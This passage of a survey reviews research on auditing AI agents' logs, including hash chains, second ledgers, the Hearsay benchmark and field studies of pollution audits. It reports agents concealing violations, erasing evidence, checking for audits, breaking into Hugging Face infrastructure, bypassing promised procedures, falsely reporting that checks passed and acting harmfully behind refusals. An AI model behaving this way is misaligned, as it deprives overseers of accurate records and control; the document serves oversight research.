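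### What it takes to support a claim

Zhao derives three conditions for a "supported" verdict, each by building a pair of worlds that the auditor cannot distinguish.

*Coverage by an independent record* comes first. Adding one email without a grant to any world in which the claim is true makes the claim false. If the audited party omits that email from its log and no independent record includes it, the auditor reads the same records as before. By Lemma 1, no sound rule can return "supported" from such records. Financial auditors face the same difficulty when they test whether a company's books are complete, so they start from outside documents, such as third-party confirmations, and trace them into the books. An AI agent's log has no outside counterpart unless somebody builds one.

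An independent record of the emails still doesn't establish that anyone approved them. *Authorization bound to the action's arguments* requires an independent record that a person approved the specific values that determine the action's effect, here the recipient and the attachment. Suppose the permission server records the recipient but not the attachment. Its record would be the same whether the person approved the file that was sent or approved a harmless summary and the agent attached the whole client folder instead. For the same reason, a log can't establish approval if the only evidence of it comes from the agent's own chat window. Zhao adds that even a perfect grant of permission does not show what the approver understood.

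The last condition, *completeness beyond integrity*, concerns the security features that vendors often present as proof that a log is trustworthy.

### How a hash chain works, and the email it cannot reveal

A *hash function* turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always produces the same string, and nobody can feasibly find different data that produces it too. A firm can use one to seal a log of three emails as follows:

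1. The logging program computes a hash h₁ from the first entry.
2. It computes h₂ from the second entry together with h₁, and h₃ from the third entry together with h₂. Each hash therefore depends on every entry so far.
3. It signs h₃ with a private key, a secret number that only the firm holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this key produced the signature.
4. An auditor who receives the log recomputes the three hashes and compares the last one with the signed value.

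If someone without the private key changes the recipient in the first entry, h₁ changes, which changes h₂ and then h₃. The new h₃ no longer matches the signature. Someone with the key can change the entry, recompute all three hashes and sign the new h₃, and the altered log will pass every check. To guard against this, the firm can regularly send its latest hash to an outside party, which keeps it as a *checkpoint*. If someone rewrites the chain after that, it will no longer match the checkpoint.

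Hash chains, signatures and outside checkpoints can't reveal an email that never entered the chain. In Zhao's case, the agent's log for March holds three emails, and its chain and signature verify. The mail gateway's log holds four external emails with attachments from the agent's account. As with the shop's filtered log, the missing entry leaves no trace in the agent's log, because the calculation doesn't depend on how many emails the agent sent. An outside checkpoint doesn't help, because the firm computes it from the entries it chose to include. The entries, hashes, signature and checkpoint are the same whether or not the firm omitted a violation. Lemma 1 therefore applies again, and these devices can't justify "supported", however many the firm adds.

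| What happened to the log | Chain with the firm's own signature | Outside checkpoint as well | Comparison with the gateway's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone without the key edited an entry | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it if the gateway logs the same detail |
| Someone with the key rewrote the chain after a checkpoint | Does not reveal it | Reveals it | Reveals it if the gateway logs the same detail |
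| Someone with the key rewrote the chain before any checkpoint | Does not reveal it | Does not reveal it | Reveals it if the gateway logs the same detail |
| The harness never wrote an entry for an email | Does not reveal it | Does not reveal it | Reveals it |

The fourth email doesn't settle the claim about March, because the records don't show who sent it. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypasses its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The permission server holds no matching grant, but the claim covers only emails that the agent sent, so an email sent by a person wouldn't contradict it. Zhao's verdict on this email is therefore undecidable. If the gateway had also logged which program connected to it, and that program was the agent, Proposition 1 would apply and the email would contradict the claim, provided the grant log was complete.

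*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) ranks such protections by the strongest adversary that the evidence can survive. An agent's own account of its work ranks lowest because it survives none. Logs that the provider controls can survive a dishonest agent but not a dishonest provider. Records with outside checkpoints survive tampering that happens after the firm has committed to them. Records that a program generates inside specially protected hardware rank highest because the hardware also prevents fabrication beforehand. Even records that resist every adversary on the scale may cover only part of what happened, so the paper's rule is that records of unknown scope don't count as evidence about the whole.

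Zhao's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a guarantee. For example, the auditor also needs a gateway that no email can bypass, or the record may be incomplete. A reference monitor needs the same property, complete mediation, to block every forbidden request.

### If the second writer is wrong or the log contains inventions

Assuming an accurate independent writer is a strong assumption. In Zhao's own example, the permission server lost an hour of its log, which can happen without dishonesty. The writers may also be less independent than they appear. The firm's identity team exports the grant log, and its IT department exports the gateway log. The model counts both as independent because they are separate from the team that runs the agent, but all three may report to the same executive. An auditor who suspects the firm, and not only the agent, would want a record from outside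 the firm, such as the bank's ledger in the refund example.

An agent might also tamper with the second record. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues that people who treat an AI system as a possible adversary should treat its transcripts and other outputs as untrusted, and should protect the systems that record and display them as critical security infrastructure. Rein also finds that current AI systems are relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning traces. Zhao's assumption may often hold for now because agents are clumsy. Sound access controls would be a stronger reason to rely on it, since the next generation of models could be better at hiding misbehaviour.

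Zhao also assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. The economics paper *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) makes a similar assumption that is easier to defend, that an AI agent can conceal a capability but cannot fake one. A model can pretend that it is unable to solve an equation, but if it really is unable, it can't produce the solution. Inventing a log entry, however, takes no more ability than omitting one. The shop's log could, for instance, contain 180 entries for refund refusals that never happened. If the auditor could be sure that the shop never invents entries, those 180 would be strong evidence that its new tool prevents violations. Otherwise they prove very little, and the auditor's odds return to 3 to 1.

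Dropping either assumption leaves the three conditions necessary, but Proposition 1 may fail. More worlds become possible, which can only add to the pairs that an auditor cannot distinguish, so a sound rule must return "undecidable" at least as often as before. Zhao applies Proposition 1 to the email that had a chat confirmation but no grant. In that case, the gateway's log shows the delivery, and the agent's own entry identifies the agent as the sender. If that entry could be invented, the gateway would have to identify the sender too. If the permission server could lose a grant without anyone noticing, the auditor might accuse a firm that had followed its policy.

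Zhao constructed the case as a teaching example and ran no agent, so it doesn't show how often real logs have missing or invented entries. Dai and colleagues added both kinds of error to real harness logs to measure how much a second record helps.

### When an agent has a reason to conceal

Zhao's proofs require only that an omission be possible. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, ask when an agent would find an omission worthwhile. Their agent first chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it takes the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much to conceal, for example by rewriting its command history, routing a step through a part of the system with weaker logging, or presenting a record of things it did not do. The agent's provider commits in advance to a lottery, with odds known to the agent, that decides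 which evaluator will check the work. The provider also sets the sanction and writes the agent's training objective.

The pay-offs are easiest to follow in simplified notation. Let g be what the agent gains from the violation compared with the authorised action, c the cost of concealing it, a the probability of an audit, d the probability that an audit still finds the evidence after the concealment, and S the sanction. The violation is then worth

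g − c − a × d × S

and the agent complies if this is below zero for every way of concealing the violation. Take a sanction of 200 and an agent with two ways to violate. It can act openly, in which case an audit always finds the evidence (c = 0, d = 1), or it can pay 20 to hide most of the evidence (c = 20, d = 0.2). The table gives the value of each for an agent with little to gain and an agent with a lot to gain. The numbers are invented for illustration.

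| Gain from violating | Audit probability | Value of an open violation | Value of a concealed violation | Agent's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10% | 5 | 1 | Violate openly |
| 25 | 20% | −15 | −3 | Comply |
| 100 | 10% | 80 | 76 | Violate openly |
| 100 | 20% | 60 | 72 | Violate and conceal |

With 100 agents of each type, doubling the audits deters half of the violations, reducing them from 200 to 100. But the agents that still violate now hide the evidence, so an audit rarely finds it. The number of violations the provider catches falls by 80%, from an average of 20 to 4. The *catch rate*, the probability of detecting an agent that still violates, drops from 10% to 4%. Gans and Holden prove that continuing violators conceal more as auditing increases, and that the catch rate can fall as a result. Each continuing violator can also cause more harm to third parties. Gans and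 Holden trace the idea to earlier work on crime, including a 2008 model by Langlais in which harsher enforcement leads to fewer arrests even as offenders commit more crimes.

The same increase in auditing causes both prevention and suppression, so a falling count of detected violations can reflect both even if nobody at the company alters the log.

### When rare audits are enough

A provider can respond by raising the sanction. Rearranging the formula shows that the audit probability needed to deter an agent is the largest value of (g − c)/d across its ways of concealing, divided by S. For the agent with a gain of 100, the open violation gives 100/1 = 100 and the concealed one gives 80/0.2 = 400. With a sanction of 200, the required audit probability is 400/200 = 2, which is impossible. With a sanction of 5,000, it is 0.08, so auditing one task in ten would be enough. Courts usually can't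 raise a fine this much, because people have limited wealth and can decline a job that carries the risk. The provider of an AI agent faces neither limit because it writes the agent's objective.

Suppose instead that, for the same cost of 20, the agent can erase the evidence so that an audit finds nothing and d = 0. The violation is then worth 80 whatever the audit probability or sanction, because the sanction never applies. Gans and Holden prove more generally that if an agent can erase the evidence for less than it gains from the violation, no combination of audits and sanctions deters every type of agent. The provider must protect the evidence, make concealment more expensive or reduce the gain.

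The agent must also be unable to find out in advance whether an audit is coming. Suppose finding out reduces its gain by 10, and it then violates only when no audit is due. Its expected gain is (1 − a) × 100 − 10, which is positive unless the provider audits at least 90% of tasks. The sanction doesn't appear in this formula, so rare audits with severe sanctions are the most vulnerable to an agent that checks for audits first. *Blindfold* (2026), which cites this result, works on keeping the audit draw secret until the agent has committed to its action, and compares the problem to malware that detects a security researcher's test environment and does nothing harmful there.

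A simple way to reduce the gain from cheating is to give credit for stopping. If a task has no authorised solution, an agent that stops earns nothing. If trying to cheat has no downside except losing the credit for the task, it is never worse than stopping, and it is better unless detection is certain. Gans and Holden argue that this describes an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents expected disqualification at worst, and no OpenAI model had ever solved most of the tasks they discussed. In Gans and Holden's analysis, the penalty was too small, and the agents had reason to learn about the grader because it was fixed in advance. Erasure of evidence was not the cause, since the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it.

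The auditor's rule for reaching verdicts also affects the operator's incentives. If an operator faces no penalty for an "undecidable" verdict, it can escape the consequences of a contradicted claim by losing the log that contradicts it. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing. Gans and Holden's argument suggests that the operator should bear much of it, at least for records it had a duty to keep.

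This theoretical model shows what an agent with certain pay-offs would do, but it does not estimate how many deployed agents have such pay-offs or how much concealment costs them. Gans and Holden note that a sanction on paper may not change how an agent ranks its actions. They also note that concealment may cost an agent nothing if it uses the provider's computers, which would make the problem harder than in the table.

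### Training that selects for concealment

An incentive model may apply to a language model that does not deliberately compare rewards, because training can favour whichever behaviour earns the most. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models a developer who penalises each instance of cheating that a monitor detects during training, so that training favours whatever earns the most after penalties. On tasks that the system is confident it can solve, the penalty can restore honest effort. On tasks where it lacks that confidence, concealed cheating replaces open cheating if concealment lowers net reward by less than the penalty it avoids and still earns more than honest work. If a task is unsolvable and both cheating and hiding it take little effort, only near-certain detection is enough to deter concealment.

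Baum (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, and adds that an agent trained against an imperfect monitor can come to treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what people want. More training may then make the agent better at evading the monitor, so a drop in detections during training could mean that the system is becoming less safe. Baum expects better monitors to help but not solve the problem. Hochberg is more hopeful about changing the rewards, and finds that withdrawing the reward for cheating, or rewarding honest reports that a task can't be solved, does not always select for concealment.

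Detections can also rise without any change in the harm. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator and a firm that can redesign a harmful practice each time it is caught, so the regulator has to detect it again. Below a certain level of investment, more monitoring gives the regulator more cases to process while the harm continues. A regulator that measured its success by caseload would appear to be doing well. If the firm uses AI to make its redesigns cheaper, the regulator must invest more to deter it.

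To check a penalty, Hochberg proposes comparing the monitor used in training with an independent monitor that was not. If the training monitor's detections fall and the independent monitor's do not, the system has probably learned to hide. The reasoning is the same as with the shop's log and the bank's ledger, and it depends on explicit assumptions about how accurately each monitor is calibrated. Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs of language models, in which *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, scored the trained models. Some models had problems despite low scores, which normally suggest good behaviour. Rescoring their outputs on frozen internal representations, which training had not altered, revealed some of these problems. Only checks on behaviour revealed others.

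## Controlled experiments on the records of AI agents

Zhao's proofs call for a second record that covers every action, but they don't show how well such a record works on real software, or how much falsification a careful reader could detect without it. Dai and colleagues measured both by running coding agents, falsifying some of the agents' logs and testing who noticed. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) compared a different account of an agent's work, its promise to follow a procedure, with the tools the agent then used.

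### How the Hearsay benchmark works

Dai and colleagues named their benchmark Hearsay after the courtroom rule that people cannot prove what they did just by describing it. Agents had to repair faulty code in fourteen tasks. Eight tasks use small invented projects to re-create failures from real incidents, such as an option that should only preview a change but makes it. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software faults.

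Five harnesses attempted each task twice, with at most seven minutes per attempt. Three were products (aider, cline and opencode) and two were research tools (SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent). The first 140 runs used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and another 140 used DeepSeek V4 Pro. The next 84 runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of the harnesses. The GPT-5.5 runs provide the best evidence about the second record, because the researchers fixed every rule for checking it before those runs began.

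Three models (Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro) and, for some questions, human volunteers then tried to work out from the logs what had happened. They received the harness's log and two files from the benchmark: the failing test's output before the run and the code changes at the end. The models had to list the agent's steps, name the fault and say whether anyone had altered the log, quoting the passages they relied on.

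### Logs that only the harness can vouch for

The audit of sixteen agent frameworks looked for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, and found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, but the harness wrote it, and in one case the harness also computed the checksum that protected it. The other thirteen kept no such log.

The sixteen include OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI but not Anthropic's Claude Code, because the audit needed public source code. Claude Sonnet 5 read each framework's code three times and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated the audit and also found no framework that qualified. Two people checked 33 verdicts, all on other properties, and agreed with 26, one too few to reach the 80% agreement that the researchers had required in advance. The result therefore depends on two models' reading of the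 code, and anyone could overturn it by finding one counterexample in the public code.

A hash chain would not have fixed these logs. Dai and colleagues added one to aider's log and then made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a closing paragraph that the model had not written, reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 what had happened in the runs with the invented paragraph, it quoted that paragraph as the agent's own report all 14 times.

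As described earlier, SWE-agent's logs omitted tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, without any tampering. GPT-5.5 sent 412 tool calls in those runs, and 37 were missing from the logs. Of these, 21 were missing because the model had sent several calls at once, 14 because it had added a setting that SWE-agent rejects, and two for unknown reasons.

SWE-agent lost fewer entries with other models. By a slightly narrower count, its logs were misleading in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. A company could therefore start losing log entries by upgrading its model, even if it didn't change its logging. Most of the other harnesses did better. Of the 365 logs that nobody had altered, 33 were misleading, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

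### What readers noticed

For the tampering test, the researchers changed one entry in each of 115 logs, deleting 46 entries, rewriting 28 (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one) and inventing 41. They refined the changes until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and altered logs side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. DeepSeek V4 Pro picked it 61% of the time, which is significantly better than guessing. The results therefore apply to fairly careful tampering, and readers would probably catch more of the clumsier tampering.

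| Reader | Named the fault in the code | Flagged altered logs | Flagged unaltered logs | Flagged logs with a deleted entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% | 22% |
| People, by majority vote | 79% (11 of 14 runs) | 37% | 10% | 35% |

The logs clearly helped the models find faults, since no model named the fault in more than 17% of runs from the final code alone. The success rates depend on the grader. The strictest of three grading models accepted 72% of Claude's answers, and the most lenient accepted 97%. Much of the information in the harness's log was also available elsewhere. Without that log, Claude named the fault in 86% of runs, using the benchmark's two files and the sandbox's records of processes, file changes and screen output.

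Noticing tampering was much harder. Gemini caught 85% of the altered logs but also flagged many honest ones. If 100 of 1,000 logs had been altered, Gemini would flag about 85 of those and 375 honest ones, so fewer than one in five of its warnings would be right. Claude would flag 49 of the altered logs and 47 honest ones.

Deleted entries matter most for evidence suppression, and DeepSeek could hardly detect them. It flagged 22% of the logs with a deletion and 20% of the unaltered logs. Telling the models to be suspicious didn't help. When asked outright whether aider's logs were faithful, DeepSeek rejected 11 of 14 intact logs and only 8 of the 14 with a missing reply. Claude rejected 5 of 13 intact logs and 7 of the 14 with a missing reply.

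The direct question did help with inventions. Claude now objected to all 14 of the invented paragraphs that it had earlier quoted as the agent's report, and DeepSeek objected to 11. Those logs included a claim that a test had been run but no test output, which a suspicious reader could notice, whereas deleting a reply left no comparable clue.

The models also overstated how much of their evidence was corroborated. Dai and colleagues counted a quoted passage as *corroborated* if it was anything other than the agent's own words. For example, a test result that the harness had filed would count, but the agent's remark that all checks had passed would not. This standard is lenient, since the harness wrote down the test result too. Even so, Claude labelled 87% of its quotations as corroborated when only 69% met the standard. The figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek.

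The researchers predicted that Claude would overrate its evidence by at least 10 percentage points on the GPT-5.5 runs, and it did so by 30. Five people who checked a sample of 100 quotations agreed with the automatic labels on 82. Where they disagreed about who had written a passage, they were usually stricter than the labels, so these figures may understate how much the models overrate their evidence. A company that uses a language model to review its agents' logs should not rely on the model's account of how well supported its findings are.

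### A second ledger outside the harness

A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so Dai and colleagues kept a second record of both. One program copied every message between the harness and the model, and another logged every process that started and every file that changed. Both wrote to a ledger that the harness did not control.

A script then compared the ledger with the harness's log in both directions to find omissions, inventions and rewrites. It did not have to judge whether an entry looked plausible, the task at which the readers had failed.

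| Test | Alterations reported | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 of 115 with only the exceptions named in advance |

The two false-alarm figures for the DeepSeek runs differ because some log entries legitimately have no counterpart in the ledger. The most common is the last tool output of a run, which the harness logs but never sends to the model. The script needs a list of such exceptions. With the list the researchers specified in advance, it wrongly flagged 37 unaltered logs. They extended the list after reading those logs, and the number fell to one.

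The GPT-5.5 runs are the fairer test because their exception list was final before the logs existed, whereas a list written afterwards could make any detector look good. The script reported missing entries in 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, but SWE-agent really had lost those calls. The figure of 52 of 56 is slightly too high. It includes eight deletions from opencode's logs, and the scoring script chosen in advance found only three of them because it could not read that log format properly.

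A detector that rarely raises an alarm would also produce no false alarms, so the researchers compared 199 unaltered logs with the ledger of a run on a different task. The script flagged all 199.

DeepSeek V4 Pro also received the rules, the exceptions and the ledger, and was asked to add false entries that the script would miss. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine entry succeeded because the script checked only whether the text appeared somewhere in the ledger. A stricter version, which limits how often a ledger entry can be used to verify text in the log, caught all 50 attempts in the second round but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered cline logs.

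Copying messages is not enough if the messages are false. In another 14 runs, the researchers rigged the harness to change failed test results to passes before the model received them. The false results appeared in both the harness's log and the ledger's copy of the messages. The ledger's other half still held the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed, and there were no false alarms in 14 control runs.

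The ledger did little to help the model readers. Their success at naming the fault changed by about two points or less on the Claude runs, and Claude's fell by six points on the GPT-5.5 runs. Most of what they quoted from the ledger was the agent's own words, and the ledger proves only that the agent produced them. The researchers did not ask the models to use the ledger to look for alterations, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could do what the script does.

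### What the ledger cannot see or change

The ledger would not expose a prompt invented by the harness, because nothing outside the harness records the prompts it writes. It also holds only the exit code for a run's last tool output, not the text. An operator who controls the ledger could rewrite it. To test for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger. But the provider returned only about three-quarters of the calls for cline and opencode.

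The ledger was complete partly because the sandbox in the GPT-5.5 runs let the harness reach the network only through the program that copied its messages. This applies complete mediation to recording instead of blocking. An agent that issues refunds and sends emails would need such a program on each route. The benchmark covers one operator and programming tasks that take a few minutes, so it doesn't measure that harder case.

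The experiment also cannot show whether better records change behaviour. The tasks were repairs and included no forbidden action that the agent might be tempted to take. The researchers did not vary whether anyone knew about the ledger, and no manager withdrew an agent's access because of what the script found. A second ledger may well deter violations or lead people to stop them, but to show this, researchers would have to give the ledger to some teams and not others, then compare how many violations each group's agents commit.

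### Promises compared with tool calls

An agent's statement that it will follow a procedure, or that it has done so, is also a record. In Shin's main test, a model was supposed to check 50 files by opening each one individually, but it could also call a tool that handled them all at once. Someone who read only the reply might see a promise to read every file, while the tool log showed a single batch call.

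Shin defines the *compliance gap* as the share of sessions in which the model says it will follow the procedure, minus the share in which the tool log shows that it did. With the default wording, none of the six models opened any file individually in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure and bypassed it in all ten of its sessions, a gap of 100 percentage points. Shin summarises the default wording as "check these files", so it is somewhat unclear how firmly the models were told to read each file individually.

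Other procedures produced very different results:

| Task | What the model had to do | Average compliance | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reading | Open each file individually | 0% | 0% |
| Privacy | Find personal data, mask it, then analyse the file | 4% | 0–12% |
| Cross-reference | Read three sources individually, compare them, then decide | 20% | 0–100% |
| Interleaved reporting | Read a file and report on it before going on | 63% | 0–100% |
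| Audit trail | Record a reason for each decision | 97% | 88–100% |

The contrast between the privacy and audit-trail tasks is the result most relevant to safety records. The models almost always recorded reasons for their decisions but almost never masked private data first. A company that checked only whether its agents kept an audit trail would be reassured but learn nothing about the masking. However, the two tasks were separate experiments, so Shin did not observe agents writing a full audit trail about data they had failed to mask. The 97% figure also measures only whether a reason accompanied each decision, not whether the reason was true.

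Shin attributes the pattern to model training, in which the people who rate answers reward detailed explanations but cannot tell from the text whether the model followed a procedure. This explanation fits the results, but no experiment varied the reward to test it. The tasks also differ in other ways. For example, masking adds a separate step before the work can start, while writing a reason is part of composing an answer.

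When Shin removed the batch tools, average compliance rose from 0% to 75%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini went from 0% to 100%, while Llama 3.3 70B reached only 24%. Removing the tools is prevention in the sense used here, because the shortcut no longer existed. The higher compliance does not show that the models had become more willing to follow instructions, and the Llama result suggests that blocking a shortcut may leave the required work undone.

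Shin treats the tool log as an independent "mirror" of what the agent did. This is reasonable in an experiment where the researcher runs the software and has checked it. In a deployed product, the harness writes the log, and it may be incomplete, as SWE-agent's was.

### Whether the gap is inevitable

Shin argues that the gap is "structurally inevitable" when training rewards only a model's text, and offers a theorem in support. The argument starts with a model that earns the highest possible reward. Because the reward ignores actions, another model could write the same text, earn the same reward and follow the procedure more faithfully. This is correct, but so far it shows only that such training permits a gap, since training could also produce the more faithful model.

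To argue for inevitability, Shin also assumes that training rewards promises and that models drift towards shortcuts. Both assumptions about training are plausible, but neither follows from the theorem. The first also does not cover all training, since developers can reward agents for the results of their actions, such as code that passes its tests. Rewarding results would not by itself teach a model to open files individually, but a reward based on checking the tool log could, and Shin accepts that the theorem does not cover such rewards.

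The experiments are also evidence that this behavior isn't a fixed property of the models. When the instruction explicitly banned batch reading, four of the six models achieved at least 90% compliance, while GPT-4o remained at 0% and Llama 3.3 70B at 10%. In another experiment, which used the default wording, a single correction during the session restored compliance in all 30 sessions. The default behavior is still a hazard for users who don't know they need to correct it.

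In a further theorem, Shin concludes that nobody can detect the gap from text alone. Shin defines the gap here as the part of behaviour that the text does not predict and assumes that this part is statistically independent of the text, so the conclusion follows almost by definition.

The test with human readers is more informative. Nine people judged 29 items from the text alone and agreed with one another only slightly more than by chance. A majority recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions. Language models did better in a preliminary test on the same items, averaging 40% to 53% correct, against about 33% for guessing. The text therefore held some information about what the agent had done, but far too little for an audit.

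Training a model to produce better-sounding text would not solve this. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model for the content of its visible reasoning can remove signs of misbehaviour from the reasoning while the misbehaviour continues.

### Evidence from newer models

Shin worked alone and tested models that were by late 2026 well behind the best, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Later studies have found similar mismatches in other models, usually at much lower rates, but they used different tasks and none repeated the file-reading test.

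*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) asked agents how committed they were to following the rules, then pressured them to break those rules. The agents ran on models from the GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek families. All of them expressed a strong commitment in every run, but between 2.9% and 6.2% of runs ended in a violation, depending on the model. An operator who checked only the stated commitments would have missed every violation. The question about commitment was weak because every agent gave the same answer, and a question about the specific rule might have separated the runs better.

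The reverse mismatch can also occur, with cautious text and a harmful action. *Lumen-bench* (2026) analysed 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call during a safety test. In 8.57% of them, the model refused or raised an ethical objection in its text but carried out the harmful act through the tool call. An auditor who read only the text would have counted about 1,440 harmful actions as refusals.

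Rates varied widely between models. Llama 4 Scout combined an objection with a harmful action in half of its 272 cases, and GPT-4.1 did so in 1% of its 97. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive calls, so *Lumen-bench* gives no rate for them.

Agents also give false reports after the work is done. *AgentLens* (2026) reviewed coding agents on realistic jobs and found that they broke instructions about checking their work in at least 10 of 32 reviews. Some agents reported that all checks had passed when one or more had failed or the tools to run them were missing, while others ran narrower checks than the user had asked for. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found. The share of all sessions with a false report could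 be far smaller.

Newer benchmarks have begun to judge whether a model follows a procedure by its tool calls instead of by what it says it will do, but their pass thresholds can be too low to catch a skipped step. *One Step at a Time* (2026) counts a model as following a procedure if it calls at least half of the expected tools. If scanning, masking and analysing were three separate tools, an agent could skip the masking and still pass.

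*AgentLTL* (2026) includes settings that can block a tool call before it runs, so the rule acts on the call itself instead of on the record. It also warns that stopping an agent partway through a procedure can leave a system in an inconsistent state. For example, if a shop blocked a refund after its agent had already marked the order as refunded, the record would show a refund that the customer never received.

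## Field studies from pollution control, hospitals and workplaces

The experiment by Dai and colleagues could not show whether accurate records lead anyone to behave better. Economists tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat by auditing some more accurately than others. Other researchers have compared official records with separate evidence about city air, hospital infections, workplace injuries and car exhaust. None of these studies involves AI, but in each, an organisation had some reason to keep its record clean, and somebody found another way to measure what happened.

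### Factories that chose their own auditors

Under a 1996 court scheme, heavily polluting factories in Gujarat had to send the state regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although the required visits, samples and laboratory tests cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

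The economists worked with the regulator to run a two-year experiment on 473 plants. The 240 control plants kept the old system, and the other 233, selected at random, got a new one with four parts. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced *back-checks*, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same places, typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the back-checks.

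Near the end, the engineers also back-checked some control plants without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the back-checks found 59% over it. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks placed only 19% there. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a reading just under the limit attracts little attention, and that inventing one costs less than measuring a very low one.

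Part of this gap could also have arisen because plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the engineers were. A plant could have run its filters for the auditor and switched them off afterwards, in which case the auditor's reading would have been accurate on the day. But this would not easily explain why so many readings fell just below the limit. And plants in both groups knew their audit dates, so advance notice does not explain why the new system produced different reports.

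The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey measured the plants' emissions.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit, over two years | 83% | 68% |
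| Readings within the limit in the independent survey | 57% | 60% |
| Average pollution in the independent survey | Baseline | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

The official record looked worse under the new system even though the plants polluted less. A regulator who saw only the auditors' reports would have concluded that the reform had failed.

Water pollution accounted for most of the fall in pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, as was the rise from 57% to 60% in the share of readings within the limit. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because an honest audit rarely led to severe penalties for plants only slightly over the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold.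 The average fall also depends on a few extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1%, it shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it doesn't show whether it would be enough to stop factories from choosing and paying their auditors. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. With back-checks alone, an auditor who wants to be rehired still benefits from a reputation for leniency, and an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the tests still has a reason to skip them if random assignment is the only change. Reported pollution jumped at the treated plants when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, but the researchers had not randomised that change. They also warn that the gains might fade after two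 years if auditors and back-checkers began to collude.

The audited party hires the auditor directly in every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of. Software companies generally hire their compliance auditors directly too, and there have been recent allegations of false reports in that industry.

### Automated air monitors in China

Chinese cities once reported their own air quality with little oversight. Between 2013 and 2015, the country built about 1,500 automated monitoring stations in 367 cities, according to ABFER's *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* (2026), conference slides on a newer study. Because different places switched to them on different days, economists could compare the figures just before and just after each switch.

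*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) made 654 such comparisons for PM10, airborne particles up to ten micrometres across. Its method, a *regression discontinuity*, assumes that actual pollution does not jump on the day the reporting system changes. Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the new figures were right, the old ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution (1 − 1/1.35 ≈ 0.26).

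Differences between the old and new instruments could explain part of the jump. But Greenstone and colleagues also found more underreporting in poorer cities, which is harder to blame on the equipment, and in cities where the air had actually been dirtier and officials would have had the most to hide.

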